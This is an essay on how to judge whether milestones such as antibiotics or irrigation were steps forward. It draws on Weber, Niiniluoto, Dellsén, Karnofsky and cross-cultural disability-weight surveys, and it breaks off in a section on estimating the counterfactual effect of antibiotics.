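# How to judge whether a technological or cultural milestone was a step forward

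## What calling a milestone a step forward claims

A milestone is an invention, practice or institution that changed the way many people lived. Common examples are irrigation, antibiotics, the building of cities, the abolition of slavery and the spread of democracy. Most people would call each of these a step forward. Philosophers have disagreed since the eighteenth century about what kind of judgement that is, especially about whether evidence can ever settle it.

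A century ago, doctors could do very little for a patient with a bacterial infection of the blood. Today a course of antibiotics often cures it. Someone who calls antibiotics a step forward is claiming that fewer people died of infections and that the drugs were at least part of the reason. They are also claiming that a world with fewer of these deaths is better. This last claim is a value judgement, meaning a claim that something is good, bad, better or worse, rather than a claim about what is the case. It is easy to overlook because hardly anyone disputes it.

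The Jesuit philosopher Louis Caruana, in *Science and Progress* (2002), calls the concept of progress "two-dimensional" because it has a descriptive side (a change in some direction took place) and an evaluative side (the change was an improvement). Nobody can identify progress in a series of events without first deciding what would count as better. *Vindicating Moral Progress* (2021), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, similarly separates the question of what the criteria for moral progress are from the question of whether any developments have met them.

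Caruana illustrates this with an example from biology. Humans rank highest if organisms are ranked by their ability to take in and process information about their surroundings. But if the measure is self-sufficiency, bacteria rank highest, because they can make all their own components and draw energy from inorganic compounds, while humans have to eat other organisms. Two people could disagree about which ranking shows progress even if both had the biology right.

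Caruana then turns to human history. Faster transport looks like progress until we add the state of the environment as a criterion. Caruana also suggests that antibiotics may produce more resistant pathogens than they counter. People who worry about resistance still judge antibiotics by human health, as everyone else does, but they dispute what the drugs will do in the long run, which more evidence could settle.

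### Better by what standard

On the evaluative side, the Finnish philosopher Ilkka Niiniluoto says in *Progress by Enlightenment* (2011) that a step from A to B is progressive if B is better than A by standard S. The standard is the measure of better and worse that someone uses to compare A and B. Two people with different standards can therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same change without contradicting each other.

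How much the choice of S matters varies a lot from case to case. Niiniluoto describes several indices that rank countries by something broader than income, and three of them give these positions for Norway, Finland and Zimbabwe:

| Index | What goes into it | Norway | Finland | Zimbabwe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human Development Index, 2010 | life expectancy, education, income per head | 1 | 16 | 169 (last) |
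| Prosperity Index, 2010 | economy, governance, health, safety, freedom and others | 1 | 3 | 110 (last) |
| Happy Planet Index | life satisfaction × life expectancy, relative to ecological footprint | 86 | 59 | 143 (last) |

Norway drops from first to 86th when its ecological footprint is counted, but Zimbabwe comes last on all three indices. That agreement is a little less impressive because all three include health or length of life, but it still shows that a verdict can depend on a standard in principle and, in practice, stay the same under several different standards.

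The schema needs one amendment for judging a milestone, because it compares an earlier state with a later one, and many things besides the milestone change between any two dates. To credit antibiotics with an improvement, one has to compare the world that got them with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without them.

### What Weber thought research could settle

In a 1917 essay included in *The Methodology of the Social Sciences*, the German sociologist Max Weber complained that people used the word "progress" for three different things and confused them. The essay is still one of the clearest accounts of how far evidence can support calling a milestone a step forward.

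Calling a milestone a step forward can mean that it increased differentiation, or variety. Weber's example is emotional life, in which people may come to have more kinds of response and finer shades of feeling. An observer could record such a change without approving of it. Weber thought no empirical discipline could decide whether the change makes anyone's inner life more valuable.

Calling a milestone a step forward can also mean that it was technical progress, a more effective means to an end that people take as given. Research can settle this kind of claim because it is causal. As Weber points out, to say that x is the only means of getting y is to say that y is an effect of x, with the order reversed. For example, medieval builders who wanted to support a cross-arched vault found a better way of constructing the abutments, which also let them vault spaces that were not square. A historian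 can establish all of this, but not that Gothic churches are better than Romanesque ones. Weber adds that a painter who knew nothing of perspective may have produced work fully equal to that of painters who did.

Technical progress means getting better at achieving a given end, whether or not the method is more sophisticated or the end is good. Weber describes early healers who rejected herbs that experience had shown to work and drove out demons instead, because demons were supposedly the "real" cause of the illness. Their therapy was more systematic than the herbalists' but was no better at curing people. Weber also applies the term "technical" to every sphere of action, including propaganda and the domination of human beings, so a government that gets better at deceiving its citizens has made technical progress.

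Weber's remaining meaning is an increase in value, which is what people usually mean when they call a milestone a step forward. Empirical research cannot establish that value has increased. Weber gives the example of medicine, which starts from the goal of prolonging life. A physician has no duty to prove that this goal is desirable under all conditions, and no means of proving it.

Even the technical verdict is unambiguous only when the rival means differ in nothing that anyone values except certainty, speed and the quantity they yield. A new antibiotic that cured the same infection faster, at the same price and with the same side effects, would meet this condition, but hardly any change large enough to count as a milestone would. To show how easily people miss this, Weber cites the economist Professor Liefmann, who held that producers act in an "economically correct" way when they destroy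 goods whose price has fallen below cost. According to Weber, this apparent finding depends on several unstated assumptions, including that the verdict can ignore the classes of consumers who go without.

Weber's example of Salt Lake shows the limits of research most plainly. Some of his contemporaries analysed social change in terms of adaptation to the environment. Weber replied that the few Native Americans who lived in the area before the Mormon migration were adapted just as well, or as poorly, as the populous Mormon settlements that came later. One observer may take the Mormons' numbers and material achievements as proof of their superiority, while another, who detests the means and side effects that went with Mormon ethics, may prefer the desert and the "romantic existence" of the earlier inhabitants. Weber concluded that no scientific argument can refute either judgement.

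The conclusion is probably right, but the example makes it look stronger than it is. Both observers are outsiders, and neither asks how the settlement affected the food, health and numbers of the people who already lived there. They could gather evidence on that question and agree on the answer, which would leave them less to disagree about, though they might still disagree.

Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, draws a similar distinction in more everyday terms in *What is progress?*, on The Roots of Progress. Progress in capabilities is growth in people's ability to do what they choose, through science, technology, wealth and better organisation. Progress in outcomes is movement towards whatever is ultimately valuable. For Crawford that is human well-being, which philosophers define in several competing ways. He also quotes people with quite different standards, including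 the biologist David Graber, who valued wild nature above human happiness, and a Lutheran who judged a society mainly by the share of its people who were baptised and regularly went to church. An irrigation canal adds to capabilities on anyone's view, but it is probably a loss by Graber's standard and hardly matters by the Lutheran's.

People who agree that the Apollo rockets worked disagree in the same way about whether the missions were a step forward. *Progress toward what?*, a post on a forum for people who study progress, reports that in a "highly informal sample" from the San Francisco Bay Area, some see space colonies as progress and others prefer a less technological earth.

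Crawford connects the two kinds of progress with the premise that capabilities do, on the whole, lead to better outcomes. Given a standard for outcomes, this is an empirical claim and could be false. Crawford grants that there are exceptions, such as when technology within an evil social system does more harm than good. The general tendency is therefore not enough to judge a single milestone, and someone still has to check whether it was an exception in the society that adopted it.

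### Whether figures can prove progress

The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright took the evaluative point much further. In a 1988 essay, which Niiniluoto discusses, he called progress a myth and maintained that no figures on falling illiteracy, improved sanitation or rising income per head could prove otherwise. He meant the belief that people and societies thrive better when they are free to trust reason over authority. The only measure of progress he accepted was how people thrive in the circumstances they live in.

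There is a causal gap and an evaluative gap between the figures and the conclusion. The causal gap is that literacy may have risen for reasons that have little to do with trusting reason over authority, which historians could in principle find out with better research. The evaluative gap is that "more people can read" implies "things are better" only if being able to read is good, and better statistics cannot establish that.

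Niiniluoto accepts this logic but objects to von Wright's own measure. People can feel that they are thriving in a society few readers would want to join, as in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, where the authorities keep everyone satisfied with a drug called soma. Satisfaction also depends on how close people come to getting what they aim for, so they can become more satisfied by aiming lower. People in a village who have given up hoping for clean water may say they are content. Niiniluoto points out that von Wright had seen this difficulty long before, in *The Varieties of Goodness* (1963), which holds that a standard of welfare should refer both to subjective experience and to measurable social facts. On that view, the figures on sanitation are part of the standard after all.

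So the figures can prove progress only relative to a standard that includes them. Von Wright is right that they cannot prove it by themselves, but he concluded too much from this if Niiniluoto reports his essay fairly.

The reply is weaker on who picks the standard. Niiniluoto says that in a democratic society it is up to the citizens. A vote can settle which standard a government uses, but it cannot show that the standard is correct. It also doesn't help with changes that affected people who had no vote, including everyone who lived before there were elections. Averaging the rival standards doesn't solve the problem either. Weber warned against the idea that scientists become objective by striking a "statesman-like" compromise between evaluations, since research can no more show that the middle position is correct than it can for the extremes. Niiniluoto reports a related complaint that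 the composite indices combine their components arbitrarily.

### Two meanings of "objective"

Philosophers disagree about whether verdicts on progress are just opinions if every verdict needs a standard and adopting a standard is a value judgement. In a 2023 book, Darrell Rowbottom concluded roughly that they are, at least in science. Rowbottom argued that science has no aims of its own, so no objective standard determines what counts as scientific progress, and claims about it can be true only when they express the preferences of a speaker or a group. In *Scientific Progress*, a reply to the book, Finnur Dellsén agrees that science has no aims of its own but rejects the rest of the argument.

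Dellsén first argues that standards for progress need not come from anyone's aims. Sharpening a knife improves it, at least for cutting, even though a knife has no aims. Similarly, if a friend is trying to ruin their health, you might hide their cigarettes, bring them good food and insist on walks until they become healthier. We can sensibly say that the friend's health has progressed, even though they wanted the opposite. In the same way, the aims of a milestone's inventors don't determine the standard for judging it.

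Rowbottom also argued, adapting an argument from the philosopher J. L. Mackie, that objective standards would be very strange things, and that it is hard to see where they could come from or how anyone could know about them. Dellsén concedes the difficulty but answers that it applies to every normative claim, so people who accept it have no special reason to be suspicious of progress. Dellsén adds that people have fairly productive conversations about normative questions, which suggests that they share standards widely enough for these to count as objective "in some useful sense of the term".

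The answer to Mackie's argument is sound, but it can also be used against verdicts on milestones, because if no normative claim is objective, no such verdict is either. The remark about shared standards slightly changes the subject, from whether a standard is true, which was Mackie's puzzle, to whether many people share it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* distinguishes at least four meanings of "objectivity": faithfulness to facts, absence of value commitments, freedom from personal bias, and a property of scientific communities and their practices. Verdicts on milestones need a different distinction, between two things that people often confuse when they argue about whether a milestone was a step forward. A judgement has *agreement-based objectivity* if people with different values reach it when they follow the same procedure on the same evidence. A *value-independent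 truth* is a truth about better and worse that would hold whatever anyone thought or preferred. Moral realists believe that such truths exist.

Agreement and value-independent truth can each occur without the other. People of very different outlooks might all conclude that antibiotics were a step forward, but their agreement would not show that the verdict is true independently of what people value. There could also be a truth about whether the Salt Lake settlement was an improvement that no procedure would ever bring Weber's two observers to accept. Weber's claim that science cannot settle ultimate values is compatible with a good deal of agreement-based objectivity, and technical progress is an example. Once people have settled on a standard, Niiniluoto's reply to von Wright establishes this kind of objectivity, but not value-independent truth. Rowbottom's doubts are mainly about value-independent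 truth, while Dellsén's "useful sense" is closer to agreement.

Agreement of this kind is possible even when values enter the inquiry. The philosopher Ernest Nagel hoped to keep them out by separating appraising, which means endorsing an ideal and judging something by it, from estimating, which means measuring how far something shows the features that the ideal names. Scientists would only estimate. Anna Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, objects that researchers do not make all their value choices at the start. A researcher who studies whether long commutes reduce well-being has to decide what well-being is, and then make similar decisions throughout the work of measuring it. Alexandrova calls the result a *mixed claim*, an empirical claim in which a value judgement helps define at least one variable. Claims about health are often mixed too. She thinks mixed claims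 can still be objective, provided researchers make their value choices explicit and submit them to the people concerned.

### The claim to test

Many people who accept all of this still think that one can judge effects on living conditions (health, length of life, food, shelter, safety and material means) more objectively than moral or political change. If "objectively" refers to agreement, evidence can test this thesis, because one can check whether people with different values agree more often about living conditions. If it refers to truth that doesn't depend on anyone's values, the thesis faces a serious objection. A death rate is easier to measure than an injustice, but that doesn't make the value judgement about it any truer. Dellsén's point about Mackie also applies again: any general doubt about whether slavery could be wrong independently of what people think is equally a doubt about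 whether early death could be bad.

A verdict on a milestone has four parts, and people can disagree about any of them:

- The standard, or what counts as better. Crawford and Graber would disagree about an irrigation canal here, even if they accepted every fact about it.
- The effects, or what the milestone changed in comparison with the counterfactual. Doubts about antibiotic resistance belong here.
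- The weighing of gains against losses of different kinds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress* takes an example from the economist Friedrich Hayek: trade makes people materially better off and arguably does moral damage by widening inequalities of wealth and status. Such gains and losses often have no common measure.
- The people counted. Weber's observers at Salt Lake could share a standard and agree on every effect, and still part ways over whether losses to the earlier inhabitants enter the sum.

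Only the effects are a question of evidence alone. So how objective a verdict on living conditions can be depends heavily on how much people already agree on the rest, starting with the standard.

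## Standards for living conditions and how far people agree on them

Philosophers use the term well-being for how well a life goes for the person who lives it, and they have argued since antiquity about what it consists of. Most people who write about progress think that judging a milestone such as antibiotics doesn't require settling this dispute, because health, food and survival matter on nearly every theory of well-being.

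### Three theories of well-being

Hedonists hold that a person's well-being depends only on how much pleasure and pain they experience. Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Objective-list theorists hold that certain things, such as good relationships and an understanding of the world, make a life better even for someone who neither wants nor enjoys them.

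These theories disagree about some lives. Alexandrova mentions an artist who suffers a great deal but eagerly endorses her life. A hedonist would call her badly off, while a desire theorist might call her well off. *Health, well-being, and measuring the burden of disease* (Daniel Hausman, 2012) describes a young man who is deeply committed to joining the army to help resist an invasion but is too ill to do so. On a simple desire theory the illness harms him, while a hedonist might well call him lucky to have avoided the fighting.

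Psychologists who measure well-being are divided in a similar way. Some record the balance of people's positive and negative emotions, some ask how satisfied people are with their lives overall, and some ask about several aspects of flourishing, such as competence, relationships and a sense of meaning.

### Why the verdict may not have to wait for the theory

Suppose a woman of twenty dies of a blood infection that an antibiotic would have cured. Hedonists, desire theorists and objective-list theorists can all count her death as a loss. Hedonists can point to the decades of experiences she misses, most of which she would probably have enjoyed, desire theorists to her unfulfilled plans, and objective-list theorists to the friendships and knowledge she would have gained.

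The convergence argument generalises from cases like hers. On each of the main theories, health, food and survival are either part of a good life or a means to one. A change that improves them and leaves everything else much the same therefore makes lives better on every theory, so we can judge it an improvement without knowing which theory is correct.

The argument has two limits. Survival is usually a means to a good life, but not always. A hedonist, for example, may think that another month of untreatable pain makes a life worse. Also, few milestones leave everything else unchanged. Irrigation brought more food, but it also changed how people worked and who controlled the water. The argument applies to the extra food, but it doesn't settle whether the food made up for those other changes.

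Alexandrova recommends that researchers check whether a finding holds on several conceptions of well-being. If it does, they can stop there, an approach she calls objectivity "on the cheap". Her example is measures of child well-being, which at their best track conditions that help children grow up happier, healthier and better connected to other people. She describes robustness across the theories as "the hope" in this case.

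Her example of a finding that fails the test is a 2010 article by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton. They reported that a high income improves people's evaluation of their lives but not their day-to-day emotions, so a verdict on economic growth would depend on which one we measured. The example is weaker now, because in 2023 Kahneman, Matthew Killingsworth and Barbara Mellers found that everyday happiness keeps rising with income for most people and levels off only among the least happy. So an apparent conflict between standards can sometimes come from a problem with the data.

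Researchers also disagree about whether they need a theory of well-being to measure it. *Reformed division of labor for the science of wellbeing* describes one camp that wants to build measures on philosophers' theories and another that wants to measure well-being directly and study what causes it. Alexandrova belongs to a third, which wants to develop theory and measurement together. The convergence argument gives all three camps a reason to accept figures on child deaths as relevant, whatever they think of happiness surveys.

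### Pinker's version of the argument

The psychologist Steven Pinker is probably the best-known defender of the view that human life has improved. According to a HumanProgress article about his book *Enlightenment Now*, he defines progress through comparisons that most people would accept, including that life is better than death, health better than sickness and sustenance better than hunger. Agencies collect figures on all of these, so anyone who accepts the definition can look up whether there has been progress.

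Pinker and Tupy go further in *The Golden Age of Humanity?* (2025) and argue that no one who takes part in moral argument can consistently treat well-being as unimportant. Nobody could deliberate about morality, or anything else, without being alive, healthy, nourished, educated and part of a community. People therefore claim these conditions for themselves, and because they live among others, they can't coherently deny them to everyone else.

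Even someone with an unusual standard has a reason to care about living conditions. A monk, for example, needs food to pray. But this reason justifies only as much food as praying takes, and it doesn't make living conditions more important than the goals that depend on them. The monk can agree that he needs to be alive and reasonably healthy and still judge a society by its holiness, so he could consistently prefer a devout society with a life expectancy of 50 to a secular one with a life expectancy of 80.

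The list of comparisons has a similar gap. It is nearly impossible to deny that health is better than sickness when nothing else differs, but that doesn't settle how much freedom or forest to give up for better health.

### What can be measured

In *Has life gotten better?*, Holden Karnofsky doesn't choose a single theory of well-being. He finds each of the three theories unsatisfactory alone and is inclined to use a mixture of them. So he lists sixteen questions that seem relevant to quality of life, sorts them by how well systematic data can answer them, and looks up the trends over roughly the last two centuries.

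| How measurable | What the questions are about | What he found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Particularly | poverty, hunger, physical health, violence | consistent improvement in the first three; improvement "with caveats" in violence |
| Somewhat | mental health, addiction, discrimination, treatment of children, use of time, self-assessed well-being, education, friendship | large gains in education and less discrimination; addiction worse since 1990; mental health mostly flat; patchy but mildly encouraging data on the rest |
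| Very hard | freedom, relationships, job satisfaction, meaning | patchy signs of more freedom; unknown for the rest |

The most measurable questions are nearly the same as the living conditions on which the theories converge, which helps explain why verdicts about living conditions seem so much more objective than others. People agree that hunger is bad, and they can also count the hungry. But agreement and measurability don't always go together. Almost everyone agrees that slavery is bad for the enslaved, yet Karnofsky puts it in the hardest group because he found no systematic data on how common it was. Military spending is fairly easy to count, but people disagree about whether more of it is good.

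Karnofsky finds it telling that nearly everything we can measure has improved or stayed flat. This is some evidence that unmeasured things improved too, but it isn't very strong, because governments tend to count what they are trying to change, such as infant deaths and illiteracy. Things with good data may therefore have improved more than things without. Karnofsky acknowledges that his method leaves out some of the most important questions for most eras, including how happy people were.

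Good data also cover only a short stretch of history. In an overview of the same series, Karnofsky counted 73 charts in the part of *Enlightenment Now* that argues life has improved, and only 6 started before 1700. Even for violence, which is among the easiest things to measure, he thinks it is unclear whether rates have declined robustly over the last several centuries, counting wars and large atrocities.

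### Survey evidence from five countries

People can agree that health is good and still disagree about which conditions are worse than others. Comparing a drug that prevents blindness with one that prevents back pain requires judging how bad each condition is. The best evidence on whether people in different cultures would make the same judgments is *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury* (Salomon, Vos and colleagues, 2012).

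The Global Burden of Disease Study is an international project that estimates how much health people lose to each disease. Its unit is the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, which adds the years people lose by dying early to the years they live in poor health. Each year in poor health is multiplied by a disability weight, which runs from 0, for no loss of health, to 1, for a loss as great as death. These weights allow researchers to compare untreated tuberculosis with other conditions. A revision of the study put the weight for tuberculosis without HIV at 0.331, so three years with the disease count as about one year lost to early death.

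The earlier weights came from a small group of health professionals, and critics doubted that their judgements would hold across cultures. Salomon and colleagues instead surveyed 13,902 randomly selected members of the public in a rural district of Bangladesh, three provinces of Indonesia, the Peruvian capital Lima, the Tanzanian island of Pemba, and the United States. Another 16,328 people from 167 countries took part online.

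Each person in the household surveys received 15 pairs of short descriptions, in everyday language, of two imaginary people with different health problems. They said which of the two was healthier. The researchers then gave each condition a score, chosen so that the differences between scores would best predict the answers:

P(people judge A healthier than B) = Φ(score of A − score of B)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the difference between two conditions' scores into a probability. The scores are about the same when respondents split evenly over a pair and far apart when nearly everyone picks the same person. Respondents didn't have to give numerical ratings, so the method also worked for the 43% of the Bangladeshi sample who had no schooling.

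The researchers computed the scores separately for each survey and compared them with the scores from all the surveys combined. The correlation was 0.9 or higher everywhere except Bangladesh, where it was 0.75. These figures slightly overstate the agreement, because the combined data include each survey's own answers. Comparing two surveys directly avoids this problem. The correlation between Pemba, where respondents had the least education on average, and the online survey, where 93% had been in higher education, was still very high at 0.89.

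The lower figure for Bangladesh might mean that people there saw illness differently, or that their answers contained more random error. Salomon and colleagues describe the Bangladeshi answers as the noisiest. Lack of schooling is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Pemba had even lower average education and fitted the pattern.

This is impressive evidence that people rank health problems in much the same order. But the researchers did not ask people in the household surveys how bad any condition is compared with death. To place the scores on the scale from 0 to 1, they asked some of the online respondents to compare the benefits of life-saving and disease-prevention programmes. A weight of 0.05 implies that losing one year of life is as bad as living 20 years with the condition. The researchers acknowledge that they do not know whether people on Pemba would accept that exchange.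 The cross-cultural evidence therefore lacks the comparison needed to weigh lives saved against disabilities prevented.

The weights also depend on how each condition is described. The weight for blindness fell from 0.60 in the earlier set to 0.20, and the weight for complete hearing loss was only 0.033. Salomon and colleagues suspected that some weights, such as the one for severe deafness, were low because the descriptions left out the anxiety or depression that may come with the condition. *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* added 30,660 respondents in Europe and found that its weights correlated at 0.992 with those from the previous study for the conditions both covered. But some weights, including those for hearing loss, changed substantially where researchers had rewritten the descriptions.

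Moral attitudes may have affected the answers too. Most descriptions left out the cause of a problem, but those for drug addiction mentioned the drug use. The weight for heroin and other opioid dependence was 0.64, higher than the weight for untreated AIDS. Salomon and colleagues thought disapproval might have raised the drug weights. If so, part of the agreement in the study came from leaving causes out of most descriptions, which gave people little to disapprove of.

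### Healthier is not the same as better off

The respondents judged who was healthier, not whose life was better. Hausman's essay explains why the distinction matters. Many people who lose the use of their legs adapt and go on to live excellent lives. A measure of health should still record their paraplegia as a serious disability, but a measure of well-being might record hardly any loss.

The philosopher John Broome argued that the burden of disease should be measured by its effect on well-being, because the harm an illness does depends on everything else in a person's life. Asthma is less bad for someone with good housing, and blindness is less bad for someone with access to the internet. Since the same illness can harm people by different amounts, no single number will be right for everyone who has it.

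Hausman accepts much of this but defends measuring health separately. Health matters for people's opportunities and independence as well as their well-being, and health economists cannot predict everything else that will affect how people's lives go. One possible compromise is to average a condition's value across different sets of circumstances, weighted by how common each set is. Another is to use the condition's value in one standard set of circumstances.

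He also denies that anyone can literally measure a quantity of health. If one person sees badly and another walks badly, there may be no fact about which of them has more health, just as there is no fact about whether six apples and two loaves make a bigger basket than two apples and six loaves. People can only say which condition they think is worse. On this view, Salomon and colleagues found that people in very different places evaluate losses of health alike, not that they share a perception of amounts of health. For judging milestones, that is arguably the more useful result.

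People might agree less about whole lives than about health. Salomon and colleagues suggest that asking about health instead of welfare may be an important reason their results were consistent. The charity research group Rethink Priorities notes that measures of this kind leave out an illness's effects on a patient's relationships, work and hobbies, and capture its effects on carers poorly. A milestone that changed all these things could get the same score in Lima and on Pemba even if people in the two places disagreed about whether it had improved their lives.

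### How values get into the measures

Ernest Nagel used anaemia to illustrate his distinction between characterising judgements, which are estimates, and appraising judgements. A physiologist who reports that an animal is anaemic makes a characterising judgement that its blood has fewer red cells than normal. Adding that anaemia is a bad condition for the animal is an appraising judgement, which the physiologist can leave out.

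The distinction works well for a blood count. It is harder to apply to the disability weight for severe anaemia, 0.164, because that number is meant to measure how bad the condition is. Even if the researchers only characterise how bad their respondents think it is, as a follower of Nagel could reply, they still had to decide whom to ask. Doctors know about more conditions, while patients know their own condition best but may underrate its severity because they have adapted to it. Salomon and colleagues relied mainly on the public, and one argument they cite for this rests on the value judgement that the public's views are relevant to policy in a democratic society.

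Earlier versions of the DALY contained more controversial choices. According to Schroeder's *Value choices in summary measures of population health*, the original study weighted years of life by age. The weight was zero at birth, peaked at 25 and then declined, on the grounds that people of some ages do more to make society flourish. The 28 million lost years of life that the study attributed to malaria were therefore not a count of actual years. The study also valued future health less than present health. Later versions dropped both practices.

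Schroeder argues that a measure need not take a moral position, even though weighting all ages equally is a choice. The comparison is with measuring flats by floor area. Someone who does this need not believe that a square metre of cupboard is worth as much as a square metre of kitchen, but makes a value judgement if they choose a flat by area alone. Similarly, a historian can report how many years of life antibiotics added without claiming that all years are equally valuable, but judging antibiotics by that total alone requires a claim of that kind.

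Alexandrova argues that researchers can't keep values out by turning every finding into a conditional, such as "if well-being is life satisfaction, then long commutes reduce it", as Nagel's followers might try to do. Someone must still choose which conditionals to study, because there are too many conceptions of well-being to study them all, including some that identify it with knowledge of God or with a meditative state. She also thinks philosophers should not make this choice alone, because scientists learn about values from facts. For example, developmental psychologists came to regard attachment as crucial to children's well-being because they knew what growing up in institutions did to orphans.

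So she keeps mixed claims in science but worries about two ways of misusing them. Researchers may impose a conception of well-being that the people they study have good reason to reject, or they may fail to notice that they have adopted one. She proposes three rules:

- State the value judgements in the measure.
- Check whether the finding survives if one replaces them with others that people hold.
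- If it doesn't, let the people concerned take part in choosing the measure, together with the researchers and those who will use the results.

Her model for the last rule is a consultation that Britain's Office for National Statistics ran between 2010 and 2012. The office published its proposed measures of national well-being and asked the public whether they were complete and well balanced. The final measure combined happiness and life satisfaction with items such as life expectancy and education.

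The second rule will usually be enough to judge the effect of antibiotics on deaths. An ancient irrigation system is harder to judge, because its effects may well look different under different standards and no one can consult the farmers who dug the canals.

### Happiness as a rival standard

A simpler method would be to ask people how happy they are, or how satisfied with their lives, and count a milestone as a step forward if their ratings rise. This seems to respect people's own judgement, and it sometimes leads to a different conclusion from the figures on living conditions.

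In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin reported that richer Americans were happier on average than poorer ones, but that Americans as a whole had become no happier since the 1940s, even though their incomes had risen a great deal. One explanation for this pattern, known as the Easterlin paradox, is that people compare themselves with their neighbours, so they become no happier when everyone's income rises. Another is that people adapt to what they have. The economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers disputed the pattern in 2008, arguing that happiness does tend to rise with national income, with the United States as an exception. Karnofsky also reports that life satisfaction in Europe has risen since 1973.

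There may also be less of a paradox than the answers suggest, because people can change what they mean by a number. Someone who rated their life 7 out of 10 in 1955 may have imagined a 10 as a house with a refrigerator and children who survived measles. Their granddaughter has all that, imagines something better as a 10, and also says 7. The economists Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik tried to correct for this using American surveys in which people rated both their present and past lives. They found that, after the correction, well-being in the United States had risen substantially between the 1950s and the early 2000s. The method relies on people's memories of their past lives, which are not very reliable, so the result gives reason to doubt the flat trend in the original ratings but doesn't prove that well-being rose.

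We cannot tell from flat survey answers alone whether people have adapted or rescaled. If they have adapted, they feel the same as before, and a hedonist should conclude that the change brought them little. If they have rescaled, they feel better, but the survey did not detect it.

Average happiness is also a flawed standard for judging medicine, because it leaves out people who die. If a drug saves a million people who are then as happy as everyone else, the national average stays the same. A sensible happiness standard must also count years of life, and by that standard antibiotics do very well, even if nobody's mood improved.

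Niiniluoto's objection to von Wright, that people become satisfied by lowering their aspirations, also has a long history in economics. Amartya Sen argued in the 1980s that people who have been poor for a long time may learn to be content with very little, and that their contentment does not show that they lack nothing. But adaptation is not always resignation. People with paraplegia who say that their lives are excellent are often right. A fair test might be what people would choose if they had the option. Nearly all villagers who say they are content with dirty water would take a clean supply if offered one, and that preference is a better guide to the supply's value than their satisfaction score.

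### Standards that rank something else higher

Some people reject the convergence argument because they think human well-being is the wrong thing to measure, or only a small part of what should be measured. A favourable review of *Enlightenment Now*, which Pinker reproduces among the *Book Reviews* on his website, concedes that his statistics may do little to persuade "the Nietzschean, the Millenarian, the critical theorist".

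Biocentrists hold that every living thing has a good of its own that deserves moral consideration. This goes further than concern for animals that can suffer, which already makes progress harder to judge because of factory farming. On a biocentric standard, a canal that feeds a city and drains a marsh does great harm even if no human being misses the marsh. Biocentrists disagree about how much other organisms count, and so about how great the harm is. Albert Schweitzer, who made reverence for all life the centre of his ethics, was also a doctor in central Africa. He wrote that he rejoiced over new remedies for sleeping sickness, but that whenever he saw the germs under his microscope he reflected that he was sacrificing one life to save another. He agreed that the medicine was good and differed from most doctors only in counting the germs' deaths as a loss. David Graber, who put wild nature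 above human happiness, might not have agreed that the medicine was good.

Religious standards can differ more from the usual verdict. If a soul lives forever, earthly life is a tiny part of its existence, and thirty extra years of health hardly matter next to salvation. Pinker and Tupy regard this view as dangerous because it can excuse earthly suffering and even justify inflicting it. In practice, many religious people value medicine because they regard healing the sick as a duty to God. They would welcome antibiotics, as a hedonist would, but might disagree with the hedonist about a milestone that made people healthier and less devout.

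The English writer Paul Kingsnorth argues that something like this has happened to the West as a whole. According to Pinker and Tupy, he says that Christianity gave Western societies a sacred story for 1,500 years, and that since the Enlightenment they have lost it and put nothing adequate in its place. In his view, people now live among "ruins", without a shared higher purpose.

Pinker and Tupy answer that European life expectancy has risen from 33 years in 1800 to 79 today, and that the share of European children who die before the age of five has fallen from between a third and a half to about three in a thousand. They argue that being spared the loss of a child is meaningful if anything is, and that the search for meaning is easier for people who have enough to eat.

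This is a good answer to anyone who would prefer medieval living conditions. It doesn't show that Kingsnorth is wrong about meaning, because people can be better fed and still have less sense of purpose. Neither side can currently settle this with data. Karnofsky looked for long-run figures on meaning, as distinct from life satisfaction, and found none, though he guesses that every era had plenty of people who lacked meaning.

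Kingsnorth's complaint is also about a whole civilisation, which makes it hard to apply to a particular milestone. To count lost meaning against antibiotics, one would have to show that antibiotics helped cause the loss. They may have, if people pray less when they are less afraid of dying, but that claim needs evidence. Someone who fully shares Kingsnorth's standard could still conclude that penicillin was a step forward and that the loss of meaning had other causes.

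### Does agreement make a standard correct?

Agreement about a standard does not guarantee that it is correct. Pinker and Tupy point out that most Christians were untroubled by slavery for some 1,400 years. If wide agreement were enough to make a standard correct, slavery would have been acceptable for as long as people accepted it, which hardly anyone today believes.

Agreement can still be evidence if people reached their views independently. The theories of well-being are less independent than they look. Philosophers test them partly by asking whether they give plausible answers about particular lives, and would reject any theory which implied that starving made no difference to a child's well-being. The theories that survive this test therefore agree about starvation. The survey evidence is more independent, since villagers on Pemba and the online respondents probably drew their views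 from different sources. But it only covers judgments about which people are healthier, and some of the agreement may reflect only a shared understanding of the word "healthier".

People who deny that there are moral truths independent of what people value will say that a standard can be no more than shared. Moral realists will say that some standards are also true, and that those for health and survival are among the better candidates. Both groups can still test an agreement by asking who took part in it and whether it would survive the objections of those left out. The long consensus in favor of slavery fails this test because it excluded enslaved people, who could have said what was wrong with it. The consensus that disease and early death are bad does better because it includes the people who suffer most from them.

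## Antibiotics: working out what an invention caused

Almost everyone agrees that dying young of an infection is bad, so whether antibiotics were a step forward depends mainly on how many of these deaths they prevented. That number is hard to work out because death rates from infectious disease were already falling when the drugs arrived.

### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

According to *Antibiotic Resistance and the Biology of History*, pneumonia was the leading cause of death in America before the middle of the twentieth century, but not afterwards. Antibiotics did not cause this change, because heart disease had overtaken pneumonia by the early 1920s, about twenty years before penicillin reached patients.

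If we judge a drug by comparing conditions before and after it spread, we attribute to it the effects of everything else that changed during that time. Christensen (2021), in *Drugs That Changed Society*, points out that antibiotics arrived alongside sewers, piped drinking water and higher living standards. Any of these could have reduced deaths from infection without the drugs.

A drug's effect on deaths is the difference between how many people died and how many would have died without it (the counterfactual). Suppose a disease kills 100 people a year in some city when a drug arrives, and 30 a year ten years later. If deaths would otherwise have stayed at 100 a year, the drug saved 70 lives in that tenth year. If deaths were already falling by 5 a year and would have kept falling at that rate, the disease would have killed 50 people that year, so the drug saved only 20. If deaths had been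 rising by 5 a year instead, it saved 120. The earlier death rate is a good guide to the counterfactual only if nothing else was changing.

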